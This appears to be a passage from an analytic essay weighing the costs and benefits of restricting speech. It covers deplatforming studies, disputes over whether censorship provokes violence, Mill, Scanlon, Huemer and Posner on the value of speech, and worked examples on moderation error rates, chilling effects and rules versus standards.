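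Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, studied about 30,000 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a site that is popular with the far right and removes almost nothing, and recorded when Twitter suspended any of them. After a suspension, people posted more hate speech on Gab relative to those who had kept their Twitter accounts. Mitts treats the timing of suspensions as arbitrary, but Twitter may have been more likely to suspend people who were becoming angrier anyway.

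Someone who can no longer post on Twitter has more time for Gab, so hate speech can rise on Gab without rising overall. Gab's audience is also much smaller. Mitts gives the example of Britain First, a British hate group that had 1.8 million Facebook followers. After Facebook banned it in 2018, it moved to Gab and Telegram and never recovered a comparable following. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title.

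After a mob stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, several large platforms banned thousands of accounts. In *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, Buntain, Innes and colleagues found that many users told their mainstream audiences they were joining alternative sites. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) summarises the result as less toxicity on mainstream platforms and more on the alternatives. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) studied Gettr, another alternative site. They found that people whom Twitter had banned posted much the same things as people who still used both sites, but were more likely to stay on Gettr.

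Some of the displaced hostility also returns to the original platform. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) followed people who joined a fringe site while remaining on Reddit, and found that they became more toxic on Reddit. The effect grew with the time they spent on the fringe site. A platform that counts only the members who leave would miss this increase.

Researchers have trouble establishing who moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that identical usernames belonged to the same person, which let them match 8,651 members of the Trump forum but only 286 incels. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) instead measured activity and talk of migration on Voat, a rival to Reddit. It warns that the two can diverge after a ban and that neither proves that particular people moved.

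NetzDG covered only large platforms, so users could move to smaller ones. VOX-Pol's *Escape Routes* describes far-right activists who, under pressure from the law and the platforms' own rules, posted links on mainstream sites showing subscribers where else to find them. Stricter rules on all platforms at once would make moving harder. But Mitts's *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025) found that extremist organisations respond to such rules by spreading their material through unofficial accounts, according to a review on Lawfare.

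### Whether suppression provokes violence

Suppression could cause violence in several ways. People who cannot complain in public might turn to force, an idea often called the safety valve. A ban might also convince them that the authorities are their enemies, or hide some plots that the police could otherwise have stopped. Mitts reports that critics of bans raise this last worry. It is most serious when people move to private channels, since the police can still read posts on a public site such as Gab.

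The Danish lawyer and free speech campaigner Jacob Mchangama thinks these effects are large enough that censorship usually backfires in liberal democracies. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he described his study with the political scientist Rasmus Fonnesbæk Andersen, which found that countries with stronger protection for free speech tended to have less social conflict. The exception was the most closed societies, where loosening censorship could make existing conflicts worse. Mchangama concluded that political and religious violence should be expected "to increase rather than decrease" when liberal democracies fight extremism with censorship. He also quoted Nelson Mandela, who told the court at his 1964 trial that he had turned to sabotage after legislation closed every lawful way to oppose white supremacy.

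Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who defends hate speech laws, questioned the study in Cato Unbound's *Some Questions for Jacob Mchangama* (2018). He wrote that the United States is the only advanced democracy without such laws, and asked whether the study had simply compared it with the rest. He also asked how the study classified a British law that bans stirring up religious hatred but expressly protects ridicule and insult of religions. Because countries start with different amounts of racial hostility, he argued, judging Britain's laws would require comparing the conflict Britain has with what it would have had without them, rather than with the conflict in America. He added that a country without hate speech laws may still punish speakers socially, as when an American network cancelled Roseanne Barr's successful show within a day of her racist tweet.

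Mchangama replied in Cato Unbound's *Data about Free Speech and Violence* that the study covered most countries with at least a million people and measured freedom of expression as a whole. He had not isolated hate speech laws or claimed that hate speech never makes conflict worse. This answers Waldron's question about the United States, but it makes the study much less useful for judging any particular restriction, because a country's score depends on whether it jails journalists as well as whether it fines people for racist leaflets.

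Causation could also run the other way, since governments often censor because they face violence, and peaceful countries can more easily leave speakers alone. Mchangama acknowledged that this and other causal problems often hamper such research. He also relied on a study of right-wing violence in Western Europe, whose author thought that repression may discourage some people from joining extremist groups while pushing the most ardent activists towards terrorism. If so, the same restriction could stop a large share of violence and also cause a large amount of it.

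In *Do Blasphemy Restrictions Restrict Terrorism?*, Skjoldager Eskildsen and Bjørnskov (2024) studied blasphemy bans in up to 162 countries between 1970 and 2016. Overall, the bans were not associated with terrorism. Countries with a constitutional ban were about nine times as likely to have a terrorist attack in a given year as countries with no ban, but in years with attacks, they had about 53% fewer attacks against the government. Skjoldager Eskildsen and Bjørnskov consider such bans counterproductive on balance.

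That conclusion depends on few cases. Constitutional bans account for only about 4% of the country-years, and countries rarely adopt or repeal them, so it is hard to separate their effect from everything else about those countries. Terrorism did rise around the time that countries introduced blasphemy laws, but it changed little when they repealed them. If the laws caused attacks, repeal would probably reduce them. Governments may instead pass such laws when they already fear an attack, as Denmark's did in 2023. The study gives good reason to doubt that blasphemy bans prevent terrorism, but weaker reason to think they cause it.

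### Conflicting results and different measures

Some of these findings only appear to conflict. *Toxic Content and Engagement* (Rizzi and Stalinski, 2025) argues that regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces, whereas Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the regulated platforms gained users. These could both be true if a few thousand extremists left Facebook while many more ordinary people joined. Similarly, a banned speaker can lose most of his audience while his remaining followers become more hostile.

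The NetzDG study conflicts with Mchangama's prediction. Germany is a liberal democracy that acted against extremist speech, and hate crime there fell relative to other countries. The German study is much better evidence about this law's effects than a correlation between general freedom and general conflict, because it compares violence before and after a specific change. The comparison with other countries also measures the left-hand side of the equation directly, so it should include any violence that displacement or backlash had caused by 2020. The comparison between municipalities might miss some of that violence, because it can't detect a backlash that affected all of them equally.

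Mchangama could still be right about slower effects or harsher measures. Under NetzDG, the government threatened companies with fines, and most affected users lost a post or an account. He also mentions police raids in June 2017 on the homes of 36 people accused of online hate speech in Germany, and those seem more likely to make enemies.

The number of attacks can also fall while the total harm rises. More than three-quarters of the incidents in the municipal data were damage to refugee homes, and a count gives each the same weight as an attempted murder. The man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 was an active Gab user and publicised his attack on the site. Suppose a law prevents 250 ordinary hate crimes a year but drives some dangerous people to sites like Gab, and a massacre does as much harm as 5,000 ordinary hate crimes. The law would then do more harm than good if it raised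 the yearly chance of a massacre by more than five percentage points, an increase too small to detect in three years of crime figures.

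## The value of suppressed speech, and whether it can be weighed

In the newsletter example, the town's ban suppressed speech worth 3 units, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A real council would have to estimate V, which is harder to estimate than anything on the other side of the formula. People can at least count attacks, but nobody records the arguments that a ban stopped people from making, or what readers would have done with them.

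The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, lists three groups who lose when speech is suppressed. Speakers want to influence other people, or just to declare what they value. Audiences want information and opinions. Third parties, who may neither speak nor listen, benefit from living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture. Scanlon doubts that any single label, such as "democracy", covers all these interests. If a state banned the film *Brokeback Mountain* for showing homosexuality in a favourable light, voters would lose something relevant to future laws on gay marriage, and people would also lose a chance to influence their society's informal customs and to decide how to live.

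Regulation can also promote speech, as Hemel points out. A rule against death threats is a plausible example, since people who no longer fear for their lives may say more. V should therefore be the value of the speech a restriction removes minus the value of the speech it promotes.

### What listeners lose

Mill's case for free discussion in *On Liberty* is mostly about what listeners lose when an opinion is suppressed. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, they lose whatever the accepted opinion leaves out. If it is false, they lose the understanding that comes from having to answer it, and may hold the true opinion as a "dead dogma" whose reasons they have forgotten. Mill did not expect the fiercest disputants to learn much, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* quotes him as saying that the benefit goes to "the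 calmer and more disinterested bystander".

These three cases fit easily into an expected-value calculation. Suppose an unpopular opinion has a 2% chance of being true, an 18% chance of being partly true and an 80% chance of being false, and that hearing it would be worth 100 units if true, 10 if partly true and 1 if false. Its expected value to listeners is 2 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 4.6 units. Almost half of that comes from the 2% chance that it is true, so someone who says "this is almost certainly false" has not shown that suppressing it would lose little. A false opinion may also mislead people into doing harm, but that harm belongs in L, and subtracting it from V as well would count it twice.

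Mill also made a stronger claim, that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". Huemer (2022), in *When to Suppress Speech*, replies that this would be true only if suppressing a true opinion were infinitely bad. Otherwise it can make sense to suppress an opinion that is very likely, but not certain, to be false. If suppressing a true opinion loses 100 units and suppressing a false one gains 5, a censor should suppress an opinion whenever the chance that it is true is below about 4.8%.

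Huemer is right about the logic, but he thinks people are much too confident about political questions to use it safely. Suppose a censor is 97% sure that an opinion is false. By her own figures, suppressing it has an expected gain of about 1.9 units. If people who feel that sure are right only 80% of the time, suppressing it has an expected loss of 16 units.

Mill argued that people are more likely to discover their mistakes through discussion than by letting somebody decide which opinions they may hear. His argument does not require that truth always wins an open debate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether he believed that it does. Psychological evidence that people reason badly is a reason to have less confidence in discussion, but the person deciding what others may hear may reason just as badly.

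### Which speech survives a burden

Posner thinks political speech is easy to deter because most of its benefits go to other people. His reasoning resembles the standard economic argument about vaccination, as Hammer explains. A vaccinated person protects everybody she would otherwise have infected, but she considers mainly her own health, so too few people get vaccinated.

The speech that survives a restriction is not necessarily the most valuable. If a citizen's article exposing a corrupt mayor is worth 1 unit to her and 1,000 to her neighbours, a permit fee or small legal risk equivalent to a loss of 2 units to her is enough to stop her. An advertisement worth 50 units to a shop and 50 to its customers would easily survive the same burden. Posner thought pornography could also withstand such burdens, because the viewer pays for most of what it is worth to him.

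Readers of political speech are also easy to discourage. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little personally from being well informed. Posner concluded that most people follow politics as entertainment and will switch to another kind if political news becomes more expensive. The loss can take years to appear because, as Hammer notes, suppliers respond less in the short run, when they have already paid many of their costs. A newspaper that owns its presses may keep publishing under a new restriction that deters someone else from starting a newspaper.

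Posner's account fits ordinary citizens better than committed activists, who may get a lot of satisfaction or status from speaking. Reddit's forum for Trump supporters, for instance, lost a much larger share of its users than of its posts when it had to move. If casual participants are usually the first to give up, a small burden may remove many moderate contributions while the people most likely to be dangerous keep talking. The town would then lose much of V without reducing P much.

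A government could respond by subsidising political speech, as many governments do with vaccines. It would then have to choose whom to subsidise, and would be tempted to favour its supporters. Posner preferred the more modest policy of not worsening the shortage, which he compared to not taxing charities.

### Why audience size is a poor measure

Posner uses audience size as a proxy for V, but audience size also affects the other side of the formula, and the potential audience is no easier to observe than V. As Hammer points out, its size depends partly on how worthwhile the speech is, which is what the judge was trying to find out.

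Actual audiences are easier to count, but their size can be a badly misleading measure of the value of speech. Pornography has an enormous audience, but American courts have not treated it as especially valuable for that reason, and they strongly protect political opinions that nearly everyone rejects. A warning about a cracked dam might matter only to the twenty engineers who can repair it. In Mill's first case, where the unpopular opinion is true, counting listeners would give the opinion the least protection at the start, when hardly anybody has heard it and a ban could most easily suppress it.

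A better question is what else listeners could hear. Closing one of ten newspapers that print the same argument loses little, even if it has a million readers, while closing a small newsletter that alone reports on conditions in the local prison loses everything readers would have learned from it. Hammer adds that an idea may need a certain number of supporters before anyone takes it seriously, so even speakers who repeat each other can add value. A council could investigate what else listeners can hear and whether an idea has enough supporters to be taken seriously, without assigning a numerical value to truth.

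### Lies and sincere opinions

Huemer tries to identify a category of speech that can be suppressed with little loss. He asks when private bodies, such as companies, universities and online forums, should silence people for saying things those bodies disagree with. Google, for example, fired the engineer James Damore in 2017 after he wrote on an internal message board that average personality differences between men and women might partly explain why few women work in software engineering.

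One of two reasons Huemer considers for suppressing speech is that offensive opinions cause stress and so damage people's health. He replies that the studies usually cited as evidence examined severe, lasting stress from causes such as child abuse, war and famine, and that none looked at people who occasionally heard political views they disliked. He would still remove threats and insults aimed at someone in the conversation.

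He takes political harm more seriously. Lies have an advantage with an audience that wants entertainment, because a dishonest writer can invent whatever story people will enjoy most, while an honest one has to report what happened. Corrections help only if people will listen to them. QAnon attracted millions of followers, some of whom took part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

Against this, Huemer sets five costs of suppression:

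- The suppressor may be wrong, and on controversial questions that is quite likely.
- Suppression entrenches opposition. Conservative students who feel unable to speak in class keep their opinions and stop trusting the university, even on subjects that have nothing to do with politics.
- It corrupts debate. People with influence learn to silence an argument instead of answering it, so even a mostly correct ideology becomes cruder over time.
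- It spreads to neighbouring subjects. A cautious academic who is unsure what counts as racist may avoid the subject of race altogether.
- It weakens the arrangement by which people in liberal societies argue with their opponents instead of fighting them. One company's decision hardly affects this, but Huemer thinks each should avoid adding to the damage.

Huemer supports the first with history. The Church suppressed the view that the earth goes round the sun, the Nazis and the communists banned criticism of themselves, and Richard Nixon's administration tried to silence Daniel Ellsberg over the Vietnam War. Huemer concludes that wanting to suppress an opinion is evidence of being wrong. But these cases are a poor sample, because people remember famous mistakes better than justified removals, such as a moderator deleting a fake cancer cure.

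Huemer proposes that private bodies should suppress lies about objective facts but not sincere opinions, however misguided. He defines a lie as a statement the speaker does not believe. Whoever wrote the original QAnon posts, for example, knew that he was not a senior official with a top-secret clearance. By contrast, most people who say that immigration harms the economy believe it, though Huemer thinks they are mistaken. The five drawbacks of suppression he identifies are much smaller for lies. Suppression will not make a liar cling more tightly to a belief he never held, and there is little to learn from debating him.

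He would also let forums remove personal insults, such as a professor calling a student names, unless they concern something of public interest. Voters need to discuss whether a president is a bad person, for example.

The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to judge sincerity. Huemer admits "I don't have an algorithm" for doing so and advises moderators to treat doubtful speakers as sincere. He thinks they will make fewer mistakes judging sincerity than judging harm, because hardly anyone doubts that ideological opponents believe what they say. That seems too optimistic, since people constantly accuse politicians and television hosts of feigning beliefs for votes or ratings. One of Huemer's examples, the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, requires him to assume that Trump and his lawyers were lying, which many of Trump's supporters would dispute.

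People who repeat a lie are a bigger problem. Only a few people wrote the QAnon posts, but many thousands shared them, and most presumably believed them. If a platform removes only the liars' own posts, the story keeps circulating. Removing every copy, as Huemer's approval of the QAnon bans seems to require, silences sincere people, who may become as resentful as his conservative students.

Sincerity is also a better guide to the value of speech than to its danger. A lie has little value, but a sincere fanatic can be at least as dangerous as a liar, and a careful propagandist can mislead people with selected true facts. Huemer would generally leave such semi-honest content alone because he thinks that it probably makes up most news and political writing and that moderators could never agree on where to stop.

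Some people would make an exception for opinions that are both dangerous and completely unreasonable, such as white supremacy. Huemer answers with two stories. Adrianne Black, then known as Derek, was the child of the founder of Stormfront and a rising figure in the white nationalist movement. Fellow students persuaded Black to renounce it over a year or two of Shabbat dinners and arguments. Daryl Davis, a black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and says he directly caused 40 to 60 of them to leave.

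Huemer concedes that this evidence is anecdotal. It also comes from patient conversations between people who knew each other, so it gives little idea of what happens when a platform lets a white supremacist address a million strangers. Still, it shows that V can be above zero even for opinions that are certainly false, because some speakers change their minds after others answer them.

### Harm done by persuading people

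Scanlon once argued that some harms should not enter the calculation, however large they are. His 1972 article *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* starts from the idea that a legitimate government must regard its citizens as autonomous, meaning that they make up their own minds and are responsible for what they believe. He concluded that a government may not justify a restriction by pointing to the false beliefs that speech produces, or to harmful acts if the only connection is that the speech convinced people those acts were worth doing. He called this the Millian Principle.

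Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the principle by distinguishing between changing someone's reasons for acting and drawing attention to them. A gang leader who orders a killing or offers money for it changes the listener's reasons, as does someone who supplies the means. A pamphleteer who argues that the victim deserves to die only points out reasons that he thinks already exist. Under the principle, the government may punish the gang leader and the supplier but not the pamphleteer.

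In terms of the formula, Scanlon's principle removes the part of P that results from persuasion. Suppose that 6 of the newsletter's 7.8 units of expected harm come from its arguments and 1.8 from printing politicians' home addresses. Only the 1.8 units would count, which is less than the 5 units of harm the ban would do, so the town could not justify it. The principle still allows some weighing, since the town could consider a narrower rule against printing the addresses.

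The principle is hardest to accept when persuasion leads to many deaths. RTLM told Rwandans where to find victims, and a government could have cited that as a reason to jam the station. But the principle, taken literally, would have barred that government from counting any deaths that happened only because RTLM convinced Hutu listeners that killing was right.

Scanlon himself came to think the argument was "mistaken" and "implausibly broad" because it would also rule out laws against false advertising. Governments justify these laws by pointing out that false advertising gives people false beliefs, and the argument holds that respect for autonomy rules out that justification everywhere. He still accepts the principle for public discourse, but now as a conclusion about which powers governments can safely have. People have a strong interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a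 government that could suppress political speech for misleading them would threaten that interest. A ban on false advertising need not threaten it and may even serve it.

This revision brings Scanlon much closer to people who weigh consequences. He now says that claiming a right includes claiming that we have reason to bear the burdens it imposes, and that applying the right takes both value judgments and evidence about a regulation's effects. He differs from Posner mainly in assessing a general power instead of a particular restriction. Godfrey-Smith (2026) nonetheless uses Scanlon's earlier argument to support broad tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

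The American danger tests conflict with the idea that persuasion should not count. In his *Abrams* dissent, Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is an idea's power to win acceptance "in the competition of the market", but he kept the clear and present danger test. Kendrick (2019), in *On "Clear and Present Danger"*, observes that the market "is not free" if the test intervenes "right when an idea gains traction". If the *Abrams* leaflets had been persuasive enough to turn readers against the draft, Holmes's test might have let the government suppress them.

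The formula has the same difficulty, since persuasiveness tends to raise V and P together. But Kendrick's objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. If the feared harm is that people will oppose a war, the harm is that the speaker wins the argument, so suppression decides the debate. When the feared harm is immediate violence, such as a lynching in the next ten minutes or the mob attack in Mill's corn dealer example, nobody has time to reply, so suppression interrupts little debate.

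Kendrick adds that the test may then permit intervention too late. By the time a speaker is addressing an angry mob outside the dealer's house, the police may be unable to stop the mob. She regards the danger test as a cost-benefit analysis weighted against intervention, and says nobody has properly explained why it should be weighted by exactly that much.

### No common unit

In *Free Speech Consequentialism* (2016), the law professor Erica Goldberg argues more broadly that courts should avoid balancing the harms that speech causes against the harms that restrictions do to speech, because judges can measure neither and have no sensible way to compare them. Harms from speech depend heavily on context and often involve many people besides the speaker. Speech can also change people's minds about what counts as harmful, so a judge who relies on present opinion may suppress an argument that would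 have changed that opinion.

Hammer illustrates the measurement problem with wheat and shoes. Their intrinsic worth is hard to compare, but both have market prices, so people can compare them in dollars. Free speech and public safety have no such market. Hammer quotes the legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff, who accepted that different interests can be comparable but worried that judges would use their own preferences as the scale. Laurence Tribe warned that analysts tend to ignore or understate whatever they cannot measure. Here, that would usually mean counting the attacks and leaving out V.

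Tribe also doubted that people will trade every good for every other. Once breathable air fell to a certain level, most people would not give up any more of it, even for an unlimited right to pollute. If free speech is like that, no single exchange rate between speech and safety will work at all levels. A town might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of violence to save one newsletter, yet refuse to close its last independent newspaper for any realistic gain in safety.

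One reply is that every legal system accepts some exceptions to free speech, such as laws against threats and fraud, so everyone already weighs speech against harm. Goldberg largely agrees, quoting the literary scholar Stanley Fish's remark that "there is always an exception up one's sleeve". Her own example is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received a military honour. The leading opinion rejected balancing, but its strict test still required the justices to compare the government's interest with the burden on speech. Since she thinks some balancing is unavoidable, Goldberg would limit it to harms that resemble those caused by conduct. A physical attack prompted by speech is closer to such harms than hurt feelings are, although the link between the speech and the harm is less direct because a third person decides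 to attack.

The reply is weaker than it seems, because an exception does not have to come from weighing. Scanlon's early theory allowed the government to punish threats because a threat changes the listener's reasons, whatever the balance of harms and benefits. Still, when such a principle gives a terrible result, somebody has to decide what to do, and it is hard to see how they could decide without considering how terrible the result is.

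A second reply is that refusing to weigh speech against harm still implicitly places a value on speech. If a country allows a category of speech that it expects to lead to two deaths a year, it is accepting those deaths to keep the speech, whether or not anyone says so. Hammer makes the more general point that upholding speech often means sacrificing some other good.

Defenders of rights can object that this misdescribes their choice. A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others does so because he thinks killing the patient is not an option, not because he values one life above five. This fairly describes the surgeon's motives, but the five still die. An implied valuation is also useful for checking consistency. If the same country bans a more valuable category of speech to prevent one death every ten years, its legislators ought to explain the difference.

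### Rights as weights and thresholds

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Hammer also quotes, held that a government may not restrict speech whenever it thinks doing so would improve the general welfare, because only the rights of other individuals can compete with a right to speak. Jacobson similarly reads Mill as giving people a basic right to free speech instead of weighing harms and benefits in each case.

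Dworkin's condition rules out many restrictions, such as a ban on criticism that damages national pride. It is less helpful for speech that might get someone killed, because that person has a right not to be murdered. As Goldberg points out, unless one of two conflicting rights is absolute, choosing between them requires considering both the harm and the value of the speech.

A right can still make a big difference to the calculation. The town could give it a heavy weight. If each unit of lost speech counts three times, the burden of the newsletter ban is 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 units, and the 7.8 units of expected harm no longer justify it. The town could instead treat the right as a threshold, refusing to restrict any opinion unless the discounted expected harm is above 50 units, and only then comparing that harm with the burden of the ban.

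| How the town treats speech | Break-even probability if V = 3 | Break-even probability if V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighing | 0.64% | 0.32% |
| Lost speech counts three times | 1.40% | 0.45% |
| No restriction below 50 units of expected harm | 6.4% | 6.4% |

A weight gives the most protection to the most valuable speech, so somebody still has to estimate V. A threshold protects a silly newsletter as firmly as a brilliant one, and the town has to estimate V only when the danger is very large. That makes a threshold more attractive to anyone who thinks officials are bad at judging value. Its disadvantage is that 49 units of harm count for nothing, while 51 can count in full.

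The philosopher John Rawls proposed a different kind of threshold. As Kendrick reports his view, only a clear and present danger to the democratic order itself would justify suppressing ideas, not a danger of just any harm. This avoids choosing a number like 50. But a campaign that persuaded people to murder members of a small minority might leave elections running normally, and it would be strange if a government could never count those deaths as a reason to suppress it.

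Whether speech passes a numerical threshold also depends on how broadly officials define the category. At a probability of 1%, a single newsletter causes 7.8 units of expected harm, far below the threshold of 50, while seven similar newsletters cause about 55. The town must allow them all if it judges them one at a time, but it may ban all seven if it judges them together, because their combined harm passes the threshold and exceeds the 35 units of value lost by banning them.

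## Official error, self-censorship and the case for fixed rules

Whether officials weigh each statement or apply a threshold, they will sometimes misjudge which statements to restrict. Posner's formula represents the damage from these mistakes with a single term, E. Even careful officials can make many mistakes, mainly because dangerous speech is rare.

Suppose a platform runs a filter over a million posts, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The filter catches 90% of the dangerous posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It removes 900 dangerous posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of its removals are mistakes. Harmless posts outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them leads to more removals than there are dangerous posts.

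| Change to the example | Dangerous posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| The filter catches 99% of dangerous posts | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| The filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless posts | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 10,000 posts are dangerous | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| Only 10 posts are dangerous | 9 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

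The filter makes the right decision on 989,910 of the million posts, so the platform could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, but a filter that removed nothing would be right 99.9% of the time.

Even though the filter removes about 11 harmless posts for each dangerous one, it is worth running if a dangerous post does more than 11 times as much expected harm as the loss of a harmless one. That is easy to believe of a post giving a victim's address to people who want to kill him, but much harder to believe of an angry opinion, for which the average P is probably tiny.

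If a human reviewer checks every flagged post and judges 90% of each kind correctly, the platform removes 810 dangerous posts and 999 harmless ones, and the share of removals that are mistakes falls to 55%. This assumes that the reviewer and the filter make unrelated mistakes. That is optimistic, because a sarcastic post that fools the software may well fool the reviewer too.

The platform will also hear much more about dangerous posts it missed than about harmless posts it removed. If one of the 100 missed posts leads to an attack, reporters will ask why the platform left it up. Few will write about the 9,990 harmless posts it removed. Employees who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to remove more posts than the comparison of harms and benefits would justify.

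### The chilling effect

Counting wrongful removals also misses the chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear being punished by mistake. For example, suppose a journalist values publishing a lawful article at 20 units and would lose 1,000 if convicted. If she thinks the chance of a wrongful conviction is 3%, her expected loss is 30 units and she drops the article. At 1%, her expected loss is 10 units and she publishes.

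If every journalist with a lawful article drops it for fear of prosecution, the courts will convict no innocent journalists, and an official who counts wrongful convictions will think the law is working perfectly. A defendant who is acquitted still loses time and pays legal fees, so a journalist may have good reason to fear even a court that rarely makes mistakes.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, pointed out that laws are meant to deter, and that there is nothing wrong with frightening a fraudster into silence. But because juries misjudge facts and speakers misjudge where the legal line is, some people keep quiet even when their speech would be lawful. No legal system can eliminate these mistakes, so lawmakers have to choose whether to risk punishing more lawful speech or permitting more unlawful speech. Schauer thought that wrongly punishing lawful speech was worse,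 much as criminal courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. He concluded that the law should deliberately protect some speech that does not deserve it, to leave a margin of safety around speech that does.

American libel law has such a margin. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that states generally could not hold newspapers strictly liable for false and defamatory statements, as Renas, Hartmann and Walker explain in *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*. A public official now has to show that the newspaper knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some harmful falsehoods go unpunished as a result, but an editor can print a true story about a mayor without being certain of proving every detail in court.

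The width of the margin should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrongful restriction does nine times as much damage as wrongly leaving speech alone, officials should restrict speech only when they are more than 90% sure that it deserves restriction. If the ratio is reversed, they need only be more than 10% sure. Schauer's ranking is easy to accept for libel, which usually harms someone's reputation, but it needs more defence when the harm is a killing.

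There is little evidence on the size of the chilling effect, but it can affect readers as well as speakers. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect* describes *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a regulation that made people sign up at the post office to receive communist literature. The government threatened no punishment, but the Court thought some people who wanted the literature would be afraid to say so.

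A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured a similar effect. He counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the American government monitored the internet. Visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, although reading the articles was lawful. The size of the drop is slightly uncertain, because the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism. But visits to articles on less sensitive subjects did not fall similarly, so fear of surveillance probably explains at least some of the drop.

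In *Measuring the Chilling Effect*, Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015) looked for the effect outside speech, which American courts had treated as especially vulnerable to it. They found signs of it in abortion too. Where states restricted abortions late in pregnancy, there were also fewer of the still-lawful abortions shortly before the limit, as one would expect if doctors and patients avoid acting close to a legal limit.

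Fear of the law may not be the main cause of self-censorship. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that theories based on deterrence are too limited, and that people who are unsure how to behave tend to do what they think others expect. If so, a clearer law will help less than Schauer's argument implies, because a student who fears her classmates' disapproval will stay quiet whatever the law permits. Deterrence also requires speakers to know roughly what the law is, and many don't.

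Threatening speech can also silence people. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, points out that people who fear a speaker will physically harm them often say less, or say it differently. An official who counts the articles that a restriction would discourage should therefore also count those that threats would discourage without it. This supports a law against threats, but gives little support to a broad ban on hostile opinions, which would frighten many more lawful speakers and protect few people from violence.

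### Rules and standards

If uncertainty keeps lawful speakers quiet, one remedy is to make the law more certain. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed the costs of doing so for laws in general. He distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards.

Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first. Standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey one has to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to work out how it applies. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and 1 unit each time somebody applies it, while a standard takes 10 to write and 4 to apply. The standard takes less work in total if there are fewer than 30 cases, and the rule takes less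 if there are more. A platform that judges millions of similar posts should therefore usually have rules, but a rule may not be worth writing for a kind of speech that comes up once a decade.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when it is easier to find out what it requires. This should mean that fewer people withhold lawful speech because they are unsure whether it is allowed. The advantage disappears if people don't look up the rule, and most people who post on a platform may not, so newspapers with lawyers will benefit more.

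He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated laws, since a rule can have many conditions and a standard can be as simple as "be reasonable". Adding conditions to a fixed rule can help it catch less harmless speech and miss less dangerous speech, without giving a judge any discretion. This partly answers the common objection that fixed rules are crude, which is fair for simple rules. However, a rule with forty conditions would be hard for speakers to understand.

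### When a fixed rule does better than a judge

A fixed rule can also do more good than weighing each case. Suppose a judge faces 100 cases. Restricting speech gains 5 units in each of the 10 cases where the speech deserves restriction and loses 2 units in each of the other 90. Leaving speech alone counts as zero.

A judge who is right about 80% of each kind will restrict 8 of the 10 and 18 of the 90, for a net gain of 8 × 5 − 18 × 2 = 4. A judge who is right 75% of the time will on average restrict 7.5 and 22.5, for a net loss of 7.5. Never restricting anything would be better than relying on the second judge. A narrow rule that catches only 4 of the 10 and 1 of the 90 would be better than either judge.

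| Policy | Restricted, of the 10 that deserve it | Restricted, of the 90 that do not | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who is never wrong | 10 | 0 | +50 |
| Narrow rule | 4 | 1 | +18 |
| A judge who is right 80% of the time | 8 | 18 | +4 |
| Never restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A judge who is right 75% of the time | 7.5 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| Always restrict | 10 | 90 | −130 |

The narrow rule misses most of the speech that deserves restriction, but it does best because it rarely restricts speech that doesn't. A judge has to be right more than about 78% of the time to do better than never restricting speech, and more than about 86% to do better than the narrow rule.

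The two judges differ in accuracy by only five percentage points, but because of the base rate, one does good and the other does harm. When the 80% judge restricts something, the chance that it deserves restriction is 31%, compared with 25% for the 75% judge. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, restriction is worthwhile only if that chance is above 2/7, or about 29%.

These results depend on the numbers, and fairly modest changes can put weighing ahead.

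| Change to the example | 80% judge | 75% judge | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −7.5 | +18 |
| 30 of the 100 cases deserve restriction | +92 | +77.5 | +58 |
| Each correct restriction gains 20 | +124 | +105 | +78 |
| The rule wrongly catches 15 harmless cases | +4 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Speakers learn to evade the rule, so it catches only 1 of the 10 | +4 | −7.5 | +3 |

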